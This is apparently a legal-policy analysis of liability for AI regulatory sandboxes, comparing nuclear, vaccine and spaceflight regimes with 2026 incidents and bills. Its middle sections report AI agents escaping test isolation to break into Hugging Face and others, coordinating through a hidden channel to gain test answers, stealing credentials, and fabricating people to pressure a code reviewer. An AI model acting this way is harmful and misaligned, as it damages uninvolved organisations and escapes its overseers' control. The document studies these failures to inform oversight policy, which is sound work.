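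A legislature that restricts lawsuits can later weaken the compensation it offered in exchange. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Vaccine injury compensation in the U.S*, statements by Robert Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, suggest that he may substantially change the 1986 compensation programme. People who have lost most of their right to sue would then depend on whatever replaced it.

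### Commercial spaceflight

Before an American company launches a rocket, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the "maximum probable loss", the largest loss to third parties that has at least a one in 10 million chance of happening. The company must normally insure against that amount, up to $500 million. If claims exceed the required insurance, the 1988 law on commercial launches lets the government pay the next $1.5 billion, in 1989 dollars, which is roughly $4 billion today. The company is liable for any claims above that. Congress must approve the government's payment first, and a company guilty of wilful misconduct gets no help. Congress has authorised the arrangement only for limited periods, and by 2025 no accident had triggered it.

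The law treats passengers and people on the ground differently. The company must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and passengers must consent in writing and waive their claims against the government. Congress has barred the FAA until 2028 from making most rules for passengers' safety. People on the ground haven't consented to the risk, so the FAA protects them with numerical limits. The expected number of deaths and serious injuries among them may not exceed one per 10,000 launches, and no launch may expose any member of the public to a risk greater than one in a million.

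Sandbox authorities could copy that division, asking participants to accept an experimental product while holding the risk to outsiders below a fixed limit. They could also copy the FAA's experimental permits for companies testing reusable suborbital rockets. Congress made these permits simpler to get than full licences without asking taxpayers or victims to bear the cost of failed tests. Permit holders must still insure against harm to third parties, and the federal indemnity does not cover them.

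Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a space object must pay for damage the object does on the ground in other countries, even if no one proves fault. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million in 1981 after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris across northern Canada. No similar treaty covers damage from an AI test.

### Relief for reporting a mistake

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington crashed into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had made a similar mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped, but the crew that crashed never heard about it. The FAA set up a reporting system the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA has run the system since 1976 and removes names from the reports.

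A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. The protection does not apply to crimes or accidents, to conduct that shows a lack of competence, or to pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. It also has no effect on claims by injured people. The reporting system has collected more than two million reports.

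This is enforcement relief in exchange for information, and it does not cover accidents. An AI sandbox could use the same rule. If an agent left its test network and engineers caught it before it did any damage, the developer could report the escape without being fined. The regulator would get the near-miss reports that huge punitive damages might discourage.

The ten-day reporting deadline would have to change. A program can copy itself in seconds, so the developer would have to report an escape at once. Removing names would also achieve little in an industry with only a few leading developers, since the description of a test might identify the company. Protecting individual engineers who report a problem would be more realistic than keeping their employers anonymous.

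### Whether AI sandboxes meet the same conditions

The nuclear, vaccine and spaceflight laws limited or shared liability for activities that a regulator had already licensed or authorised. They also relied on some estimate of the possible losses, a way to trace harm to its cause, and someone able to pay. A sandbox test of an AI agent that can attack other computers may lack all of these.

| Condition | Nuclear plant | Vaccine | Rocket launch | Sandbox test of a powerful agent |
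|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Yes, a licence | Yes, though emergency authorisation needs less evidence | Yes, a licence | Permission to test, often before anyone has approved the product |
| Known range of losses | Partly; experts dispute the worst case | Mostly, for established vaccines | Yes, calculated for each launch | No |
| Identifiable cause | Usually, though not for a cancer years later | Often uncertain, so the 1986 law presumes it for listed injuries | Yes | Only if investigators recover logs or code |
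| Guaranteed payer | Yes, up to $16.3 billion | Yes under the 1986 law, from a tax on doses | Yes, up to the insured amount | Only if the authority requires one |

A defender of liability relief could object that Congress knew very little about nuclear accidents in 1957. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, but Congress still capped claims at $560 million. On this view, lawmakers can't wait for good data before helping a new industry.

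The history partly supports that, because Price-Anderson did help to create a nuclear industry. But utilities had refused to build plants without it, whereas AI companies have built the most capable models without any cap on liability. A reactor is also fixed in place inside a containment building, and its owner loses it in a serious accident. If a computer worm escaped from a test, the developer could lose customers and face lawsuits, but its data centres would still work.

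Some sandbox tests meet the conditions. A company that renews prescriptions for a few thousand patients can estimate its losses, keep records of every decision and buy malpractice insurance. But if insurers will cover a test at a reasonable price, the company has little need for a liability cap. Companies most want a cap for tests whose losses nobody can estimate or insure, and those tests least resemble a licensed launch.

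### Proposals for insurance pools

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) divides policies for harm by AI agents into ordinary lawsuits, immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits, and no-fault compensation. Trout's 2024 proposal adapts the nuclear liability model to AI lawsuits. Developers of the most capable models would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. They would have to carry insurance, and only they would be liable to the victims. The law would cap claims well above what a developer could pay by itself. Trout doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make anyone more careful.

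A cap that high takes little from victims, who could not have collected more from the company anyway. It is much easier to defend than a cap of $10 billion on a company with $50 billion. Making only the developer liable is more doubtful, because a hospital that switched off a model's safeguards to save time would escape liability for the disaster that followed. Trout cites research suggesting that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, so this problem may shrink.

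Trout's 2025 article proposes that a few leading developers each carry at least $2 billion of insurance for disasters that insurers usually exclude, such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects that some might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. He therefore wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. If they refused, the government would make insurers set up a joint pool. Developers could not use their own insurance subsidiaries, because these would do little to restrain them.

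Two billion dollars is only twice the property damage that makes a risk catastrophic in California, and 0.2% of the $1 trillion loss in the earlier example. The main benefit would have to come from inspections and from safety conditions in the insurance policies. Trout acknowledges that Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt insurers can tell which developer is riskier, but he replies that insurers can still refuse to cover any company that lacks certain precautions. That could work for precautions that experts already understand, but is less promising for dangers that a sandbox test is supposed to discover.

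A mutual would also have few members. Five AI developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match the $15 billion that 95 reactors can raise. Several might need money at once if a flaw in one widely used technique affected all of them.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes three layers like those of Price-Anderson, with the government paying for losses above what the private sector can bear. It says the government covers the top layer of the nuclear scheme, but Price-Anderson leaves that decision to Congress. A firm promise to pay for AI disasters would therefore be more generous than Price-Anderson, and the government should charge for it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggests charging fees that rise with the danger and spending the money on research to reduce it. He also points out that no government could pay after a disaster that ended human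 civilisation.

Nobody has yet formed such a pool for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that a government guarantee could cover the largest losses but has weak political support because no AI disaster has forced lawmakers to act. Bonds that pay out after a catastrophe, which insurers already use for natural disasters, need an agreed measurement to trigger payment, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Nuclear law avoids most such disputes because instruments can detect a release of radiation.

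### Compensation funds for sandbox harms

Compensation funds modeled on the one for vaccines suit smaller, more familiar injuries. Sie (2025), in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, proposes one for patients harmed by medical AI. This is probably the closest match, since doctors can examine each patient and could gradually draw up a table of typical injuries. For Utah's prescription pilots, the table might start with bleeding after an AI wrongly renewed a blood thinner.

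Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a state-backed fund that would cover every kind of AI sandbox. Tran argues that compensating victims and deterring carelessness are separate aims that need not rely on the same payment. That is right only if something else, such as risk-based premiums, keeps firms careful. Tran leaves open whether the fund should supplement lawsuits or replace them. Given the experience with the PREP Act, replacing lawsuits would be unwise until the fund has shown that it pays valid claims promptly.

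Even a well-designed fund would struggle to raise enough money. The vaccine programme can pay large awards because it collects a small tax on hundreds of millions of doses. Collecting the same 75 cents from each of 500 people in a sandbox trial would raise $375. A sandbox fund would need money from taxpayers or a levy on the whole AI industry, and it could cover a catastrophe only if the state agreed beforehand to pay any shortfall.

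## Third parties affected by AI tests in 2026

Between April and September 2026, AI agents under test or in training acted on computers belonging to people outside the tests. An AI agent is a model that works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The known damage was far smaller than the losses that nuclear insurance pools cover. But the computers' owners had not consented, and some of them did not notice the activity until the developer contacted them.

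### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into computers. The test contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out safeguards that it applies to its public products. It relied on an isolated test environment to protect everyone else, but the isolation failed. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

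The agents searched other companies' systems for answers. On 9 July they entered a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and stayed for about two and a half days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack, according to a legal complaint summarised in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

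Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the public on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company's investigators later found that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed to relate to AI tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. None of these sources gives the cost of that work. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used four accounts at four other services during the attack.

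OpenAI says that a security alert on 19 July led it to the agents, that it linked them to the intrusion at Hugging Face the next day, and that it disclosed its role on 21 July. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In both accounts, OpenAI found out days after the intrusion had ended.

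OpenAI could have known earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious the problem was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for dangerous behaviour, but did not run it on this test. The company now estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

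OpenAI had no sandbox agreement or promise of immunity, so it was exposed to damages. It could pay for an accident of this size, yet it left out a precaution it was already using elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that it underestimated the danger, and a firm that underestimates danger will respond weakly to the threat of damages.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. METR has since asked for much deeper access in such investigations. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and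 search the training data for similar incidents. A sandbox authority would need much of this access to decide whether a firm had earned relief from fines and liability.

### Lawsuits and official inquiries

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he called for the release of details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence. These measures would help defenders generally but would not compensate his company for its loss.

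In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that it might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate subcommittee also sent the company questions.

On 29 September, a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. The group did not seek damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to the case. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

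California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to end the danger and give up its gains from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab faces. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

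According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. The complaint does name more outsiders, however:

- RubyGems, a public repository of software;
- the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia;
- a German site called DseWiki;
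- Australian government websites, from which agents took data.

Stanciuc adds that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state alleges that some of the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Those employees had even less connection to the tests than their employers did.

If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, and the court order would affect OpenAI far more than the penalty would. The penalty could be much higher if the court counted each person OpenAI misled.

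Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the European Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in their cybersecurity tests. According to Uuk, the Commission later asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the earliest dated from April. The company began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July and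 the public on 30 July.

The cause was more ordinary than at OpenAI. Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other about whether the environment had internet access. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access and that everything it encountered was part of a simulation.

In the most serious incident, Claude took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, it published harmful software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the third, Claude broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

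The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and as of 30 July it was still trying to contact the third. If Anthropic had not reviewed its old records, these victims might never have known that they had a reason to sue, or whom to sue.

### The British government's own test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, had a similar failure in the same month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

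AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so no agent escaped containment in this case. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

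The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. Staff found the problem through an alert on the 28th, and they ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI later notified the affected people it could identify, worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind, and announced live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

AISI's experience weakens the argument that expert public supervision can replace penalties. AISI knows more about testing these models than most sandbox authorities are likely to. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

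### How much the incidents prove

The incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before anyone sells or releases it. Laws that protect people only after a product reaches the market would therefore come too late for some victims. The dates also show how long a tester can go without knowing what its agents have done.

| Tester | When agents reached outsiders | When the tester found out | How it came to light |
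|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face attack) | 9–13 July | 19–20 July, by its own account | Hugging Face detected the intrusion first |
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | A review of old test records |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual data traffic |

The power to suspend a dangerous test is useless while neither the firm nor the authority knows that anything is wrong. Even fast detection may not be enough. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run escaped and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for another two hours before people stepped in. In August, the company had said it expected staff to pause activity after the most severe alerts unless they could rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

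A small supervised trial could easily have missed the danger. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed. An official who watched 1,000 of those, chosen at random, would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. AISI's rate was far higher, at one run in 12, but its agents had open internet access and some of its tasks were set up wrongly. Neither rate is an estimate of how often agents will misbehave elsewhere.

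None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and nothing in the published accounts comes close to the thresholds in California's SB 53. But the attack on Hugging Face involved two of the routes to catastrophe that the law lists: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. The next such attack may not be as mild. The agents were trying to get test answers, and the harm might have been much worse if they had found a reason to shut down a hospital's network.

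The incidents also provide no direct evidence about regulatory sandboxes. Engineers call an isolated test environment a "sandbox" too, but none of the published accounts mentions a regulatory sandbox or relief from penalties. A defender of sandboxes can fairly say that a good authority would have insisted on the monitoring OpenAI left out, though a critic can reply that the authority would have had to know it was missing.

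### The Hugging Face attack under three sandbox laws

Under Article 57(12) of the EU AI Act, OpenAI could have avoided fines for the same July test if it had run the test in a regulatory sandbox, kept to a plan that an authority had approved, and followed guidance in good faith.

OpenAI might have faced few fines even without relief. Because the Act excludes most laboratory tests, OpenAI could argue that the Act's rules on AI systems never applied. The Commission could reply that the test became a real-world one, though unplanned, when the agents reached Modal and Hugging Face. The exemption probably doesn't cover the separate duties on providers of the most capable models, but the Commission gained the power to fine providers for breaching those duties only on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack.

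If a fine was possible, the exemption would depend heavily on how the authority had written the plan. If the plan required a result, such as no agent reaching an outside network, OpenAI would have failed to achieve it. If the plan instead required a measure, such as a particular kind of isolation, OpenAI could have complied fully, lost control of 700 agents, and still owed no fine.

The good-faith condition would probably not change that. OpenAI has described confusion between its teams rather than a decision to hide anything, and a company can be careless while acting in good faith. OpenAI would lose the exemption over the warning signs from late May only if the plan required it to report unexpected internet access. An authority that wants to keep its power to fine in such a case should therefore write both the result and the duty to report into the plan.

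A European company in Hugging Face's position could still claim damages. The Product Liability Directive compensates only individuals, so the company would normally have to prove fault under national law. The May warnings would be its best evidence, though the authority's review of the test would help OpenAI's defence.

A Utah agreement would have given OpenAI almost no relief, since it did not need a Utah licence for the test and no sensible official would waive the law against breaking into computers. An attack on outsiders would also exceed any reasonable limits on the test, so OpenAI would face the usual penalties. A 30-day cure period like ElizaChat's would have been pointless, since Hugging Face had ended the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it.

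Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act would waive federal regulations that hinder an AI product. To get a waiver for its test, OpenAI would have had to name a regulation that hindered it, and there is no obvious candidate. But if a future regulation required developers to isolate dangerous agents, a company could ask for that requirement to be waived. If the responsible agency missed its deadline to object, then even before an attack took place, the government would have given up its means of punishing poor isolation.

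Hugging Face could still sue, and neither the bill nor a Utah agreement would stop California from seeking penalties under its own law. But a suit under anti-hacking law could fail, because the main federal statute generally requires intentional access, California's requires knowing access, and OpenAI says it did not know what its agents were doing. Even though California bars defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, a court would have to decide whether an agent's awareness that it was breaking in counts as the company's knowledge. A negligence claim would avoid that problem, because Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI was careless and that this caused its loss.

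Hugging Face may also prefer not to sue. It has worked with OpenAI on the investigation and joined an OpenAI programme that gives cybersecurity defenders access to OpenAI's models. A smaller victim might depend even more on the developer's products. If those with the strongest claims have commercial reasons not to sue, preserving their right to do so does less to make developers careful, and public penalties matter more.

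## Bills on liability for catastrophic AI harm, and public opinion

None of the three sandbox laws would have taken away Hugging Face's claim against OpenAI. A 2026 Illinois bill could have, if the attack had caused enough death or damage. Other proposals would make developers pay for a catastrophe even if they had been careful. The Illinois bill and these proposals all cover a developer's whole business, not only a supervised trial.

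### Illinois SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444 in February 2026. Under its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the developer of a frontier model "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published two safety documents. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of two ways:

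- the model causes or materially enables it through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model acts without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, lists developing such a weapon as a critical harm in itself, but under the bill's definition it is a critical harm only if it leads to one of the listed losses.

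SB 3444 would remove a developer's entire liability once the harm reached the threshold, whereas a cap on damages would still leave the developer owing money up to a limit. A careless developer whose agent did $900 million of damage could owe all of it, while one whose agent did $1.1 billion would owe nothing. The bill's phrase "held liable" is not limited to private lawsuits, so a developer could argue that it also protects against penalties sought by the state.

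The first document is a safety protocol, which summarises how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would worry it and how it protects the model from theft. The developer chooses its own thresholds and may redact trade secrets. The developer must say whether it will use outside assessors, but need not use any. The second is a report on the test results, which the developer publishes when it releases the model. The bill does not require anyone to check either document.

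Some developers could qualify with even less effort. A developer would need no new documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by complying with another state's similar framework. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish safety documents. If courts considered that law similar enough, those companies would get immunity in Illinois for work they already had to do. A third route is more demanding because the developer must let a federal agency examine its models.

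The bill does not make clear whether its immunity covers accidents during testing. To qualify, a developer must have followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model and published its report at the time of release, but OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the July attack. Victims could reasonably argue that a developer that never met these conditions does not qualify. But the federal route sets no conditions to meet by the time of release, so a company with a federal agreement would have a better argument for immunity during a test.

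Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Anat Lior of Drexel University objects in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that recklessness is an unusual test for highly dangerous activities, where liability typically does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. OpenAI seems to have underestimated the danger before the July attack, which could be negligent without being reckless. The victims of a far worse attack would have to show that people at the company understood the warning signs and carried on anyway.

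### OpenAI's testimony and its reversal

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April. According to Tolomia, OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer testified that developers should follow one set of national rules rather than conflicting state laws. The bill partly fits that aim because it would lapse once federal law imposed overlapping requirements on developers, but they would then lose its liability shield.

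Gabriel Weil, who proposed the punitive damages for near misses, told Munis the bill was "pretty indefensible" because it gave near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Anthropic also opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations said transparency laws should make companies accountable instead of excusing them from all liability.

In May, OpenAI changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes Niedermeyer's written testimony to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to common safety standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on liability for approval. That is hard to accept, because the bill mentions the safety documents only as conditions for immunity, and its sponsor had called it "an initiative of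 OpenAI".

The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July and that it requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual independent audits of whether they follow them.

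According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, and the act expressly rules out private lawsuits over breaches of it. That clause does not by itself bar an ordinary negligence claim, and an audit showing that a company had ignored its own framework could be valuable evidence in such a case. Illinois therefore obtained more safety work than SB 3444 called for, without giving the companies immunity.

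### Ball's protection for certified developers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a narrower liability shield that is harder to earn. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers each year. Developers that joined voluntarily and met the standards would be protected from damages claims when customers misused their models.

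The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, and a private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards. The commission could revoke a private body's licence for overlooking violations. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid lenient certifiers.

The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters most for tests. If a terrorist used a certified developer's model to make a pathogen, the victims could sue the terrorist but not the developer. But the developer would remain liable if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers. Hugging Face would therefore have kept its claim, since OpenAI's own agents attacked it and no customer was involved.

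Ball compares AI developers with telephone and electricity companies, which do not pay damages when criminals use their services. The comparison works for a fraudster who asks a chatbot to polish an email. It is weaker for someone who wants help making a pathogen, because a chatbot could supply expertise the attacker lacks, which a telephone company does not, and the developer may be able to recognise and refuse the request.

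The plan also allows the law to limit the developer's protection from liability above a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or some number of deaths. The law could then remove the protection or only presume that the developer took reasonable care, which victims could try to disprove. SB 3444 does the reverse, since its protection begins when the harm becomes very large. The limit should be compulsory for catastrophic misuse, because the only other defendant will often be dead, in prison or unable to pay.

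Competition between private auditors is the main risk, because auditors whose customers can leave have a reason to be lenient. Ball prefers competition to a single government regulator, which he thinks would adapt too slowly and attract lobbying from every interest group. The threat of losing a licence helps only if the commission finds the failures before an accident reveals them. Another safeguard would be to make each auditor put up money that it would forfeit if it certified a developer carelessly.

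### What remained of the shield in California's SB 813

An early version of California's SB 813 offered a similar bargain. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, sponsored the bill. The state attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification would have given developers an affirmative defence to certain civil claims. An affirmative defence defeats a claim, in whole or in part, even if the claimant has proved everything else.

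Legislators then rewrote the bill around independent audits. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a version from January 2026 that would have created a state commission on AI standards and a new class of "independent verification organizations". The California State Assembly's *SB 813* describes a later version, which required these organisations to show a state agency that they had the necessary expertise. Their audits could check whether a model complied with state law or met an "advanced safety standard".

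Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires developers to get an audit. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, one of them provides that an audit can help mitigate legal liability for AI harms. That wording suggests a court may count an audit in the developer's favour, which is weaker than a defence that ends the case. Even without such a law, a developer could cite an audit as evidence of reasonable care.

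The new rules may also help victims. AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work or taking jobs in which they have a conflict of interest. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so a claimant who obtained them might be able to show that the developer knew about a fault. Auditors do not have to register until January 2029, though Newsom has ordered officials to bring some deadlines in the two laws forward by about a year.

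### Strict liability for catastrophic harm

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would do the opposite of SB 3444. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published the bill in July for legislators to adopt. A frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm could come from one event or accumulate over any 12 months.

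The $1 billion threshold is the same as in Illinois, but it has the opposite effect. Above it, victims would have to prove only that the model caused their loss, while below it they would still rely on existing law and often have to prove fault. Developers could not argue in their defense that the AI had acted on its own. Existing claims for negligence or defective products would remain available.

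The bill would cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and the developers would divide the cost among themselves. Victims would have six years from discovering their injury to sue. The bill would also void contracts that made smaller companies reimburse a frontier developer for its liability, and would ban forced arbitration.

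Two of its choices face serious objections. One is its treatment of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For five years after release, a developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from such a model or from versions that others built on it. Ball points out that developers often cannot monitor how these models are used, and that others can remove the safeguards cheaply. Developers might therefore stop releasing powerful open models, which would be a loss for researchers and small companies. However, a developer's inability to correct a dangerous release is also a reason for caution.

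The bill would also exempt businesses that use a model, even if they had disabled its safeguards. Another proposal from the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, handles this better. It would hold a business that deployed an AI system liable as a developer if the business substantially changed the product, or if it caused the harm by deliberately misusing the product contrary to the warranty.

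### Abnormally dangerous activities

The Future of Life Institute bases its bill on a common-law rule, one that judges developed through their decisions. Under this rule, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, must pay for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, however careful they were. An early source is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which the House of Lords held a mill owner liable when water from his new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine, although he had not been personally careless.

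American courts often consult the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law. Under its third edition, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, but only a few companies train the most capable ones, so a court might find that training or testing them is not an activity in common use.

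The first condition is harder to satisfy. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car near Chicago. The federal appeals court refused to hold the manufacturer that shipped it strictly liable, because careful handling could have prevented the leak and so negligence law was enough. A developer could make the same argument about several of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI had monitoring software that it did not run, and Anthropic and its contractor misunderstood each other about internet access. Both failures look like a lack of reasonable care, and they do not show that the danger would remain if reasonable care were taken.

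AISI's experience is better evidence for strict liability, because even an expert public body misjudged how its agents would behave. A court might still conclude that tighter internet controls would have been enough. The model bill would settle this by declaring frontier development ultra-hazardous whenever it causes a catastrophe. That is an odd way to describe the activity, since training a model is equally risky whether or not a catastrophe follows, but it makes sense as a rule about who pays because it leaves other mistakes under ordinary law.

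### Powers to halt a model

Other proposals are meant to stop harm in progress. Mondaq reports that Newsom's executive order of 18 September contemplates placing auditors inside frontier AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch". Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 and the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives also concern halting dangerous models.

A power to halt a model does not determine who pays for damage the model has already done. Victims normally keep their claims unless a statute removes them, so one kind of clause that deserves attention in such a bill is one that protects a company for obeying a shutdown order. The clause can reasonably block claims by customers who lost the service, but it should not block claims by people the model harmed before the order.

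The other kind would override state law. Most American damages claims arise under state law, so such a federal clause could abolish them without mentioning damages. In *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project criticises a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that it says would block states from enforcing any law related to the development of an AI model. A company sued over an accident while training a model could argue that such a clause covers negligence law. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that preserves damages claims.

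### Certainty for developers and proof for victims

The shields and the strict liability bill offer very different exchanges:

| Proposal | Trigger | What the developer must do | What it is spared | What victims keep | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon or an autonomous crime | Publish two safety documents or use an equivalent route | All liability for the harm, unless it was intentional or reckless | Claims for intentional or reckless harm, and claims against others | Returned to the Assignments Committee in May 2026 |
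| Ball's plan | Misuse by a customer | Pass a private body's annual audits | Damages for the misuse | Claims for loss of control or gross negligence, and claims against the customer | Proposed in a 2025 paper |
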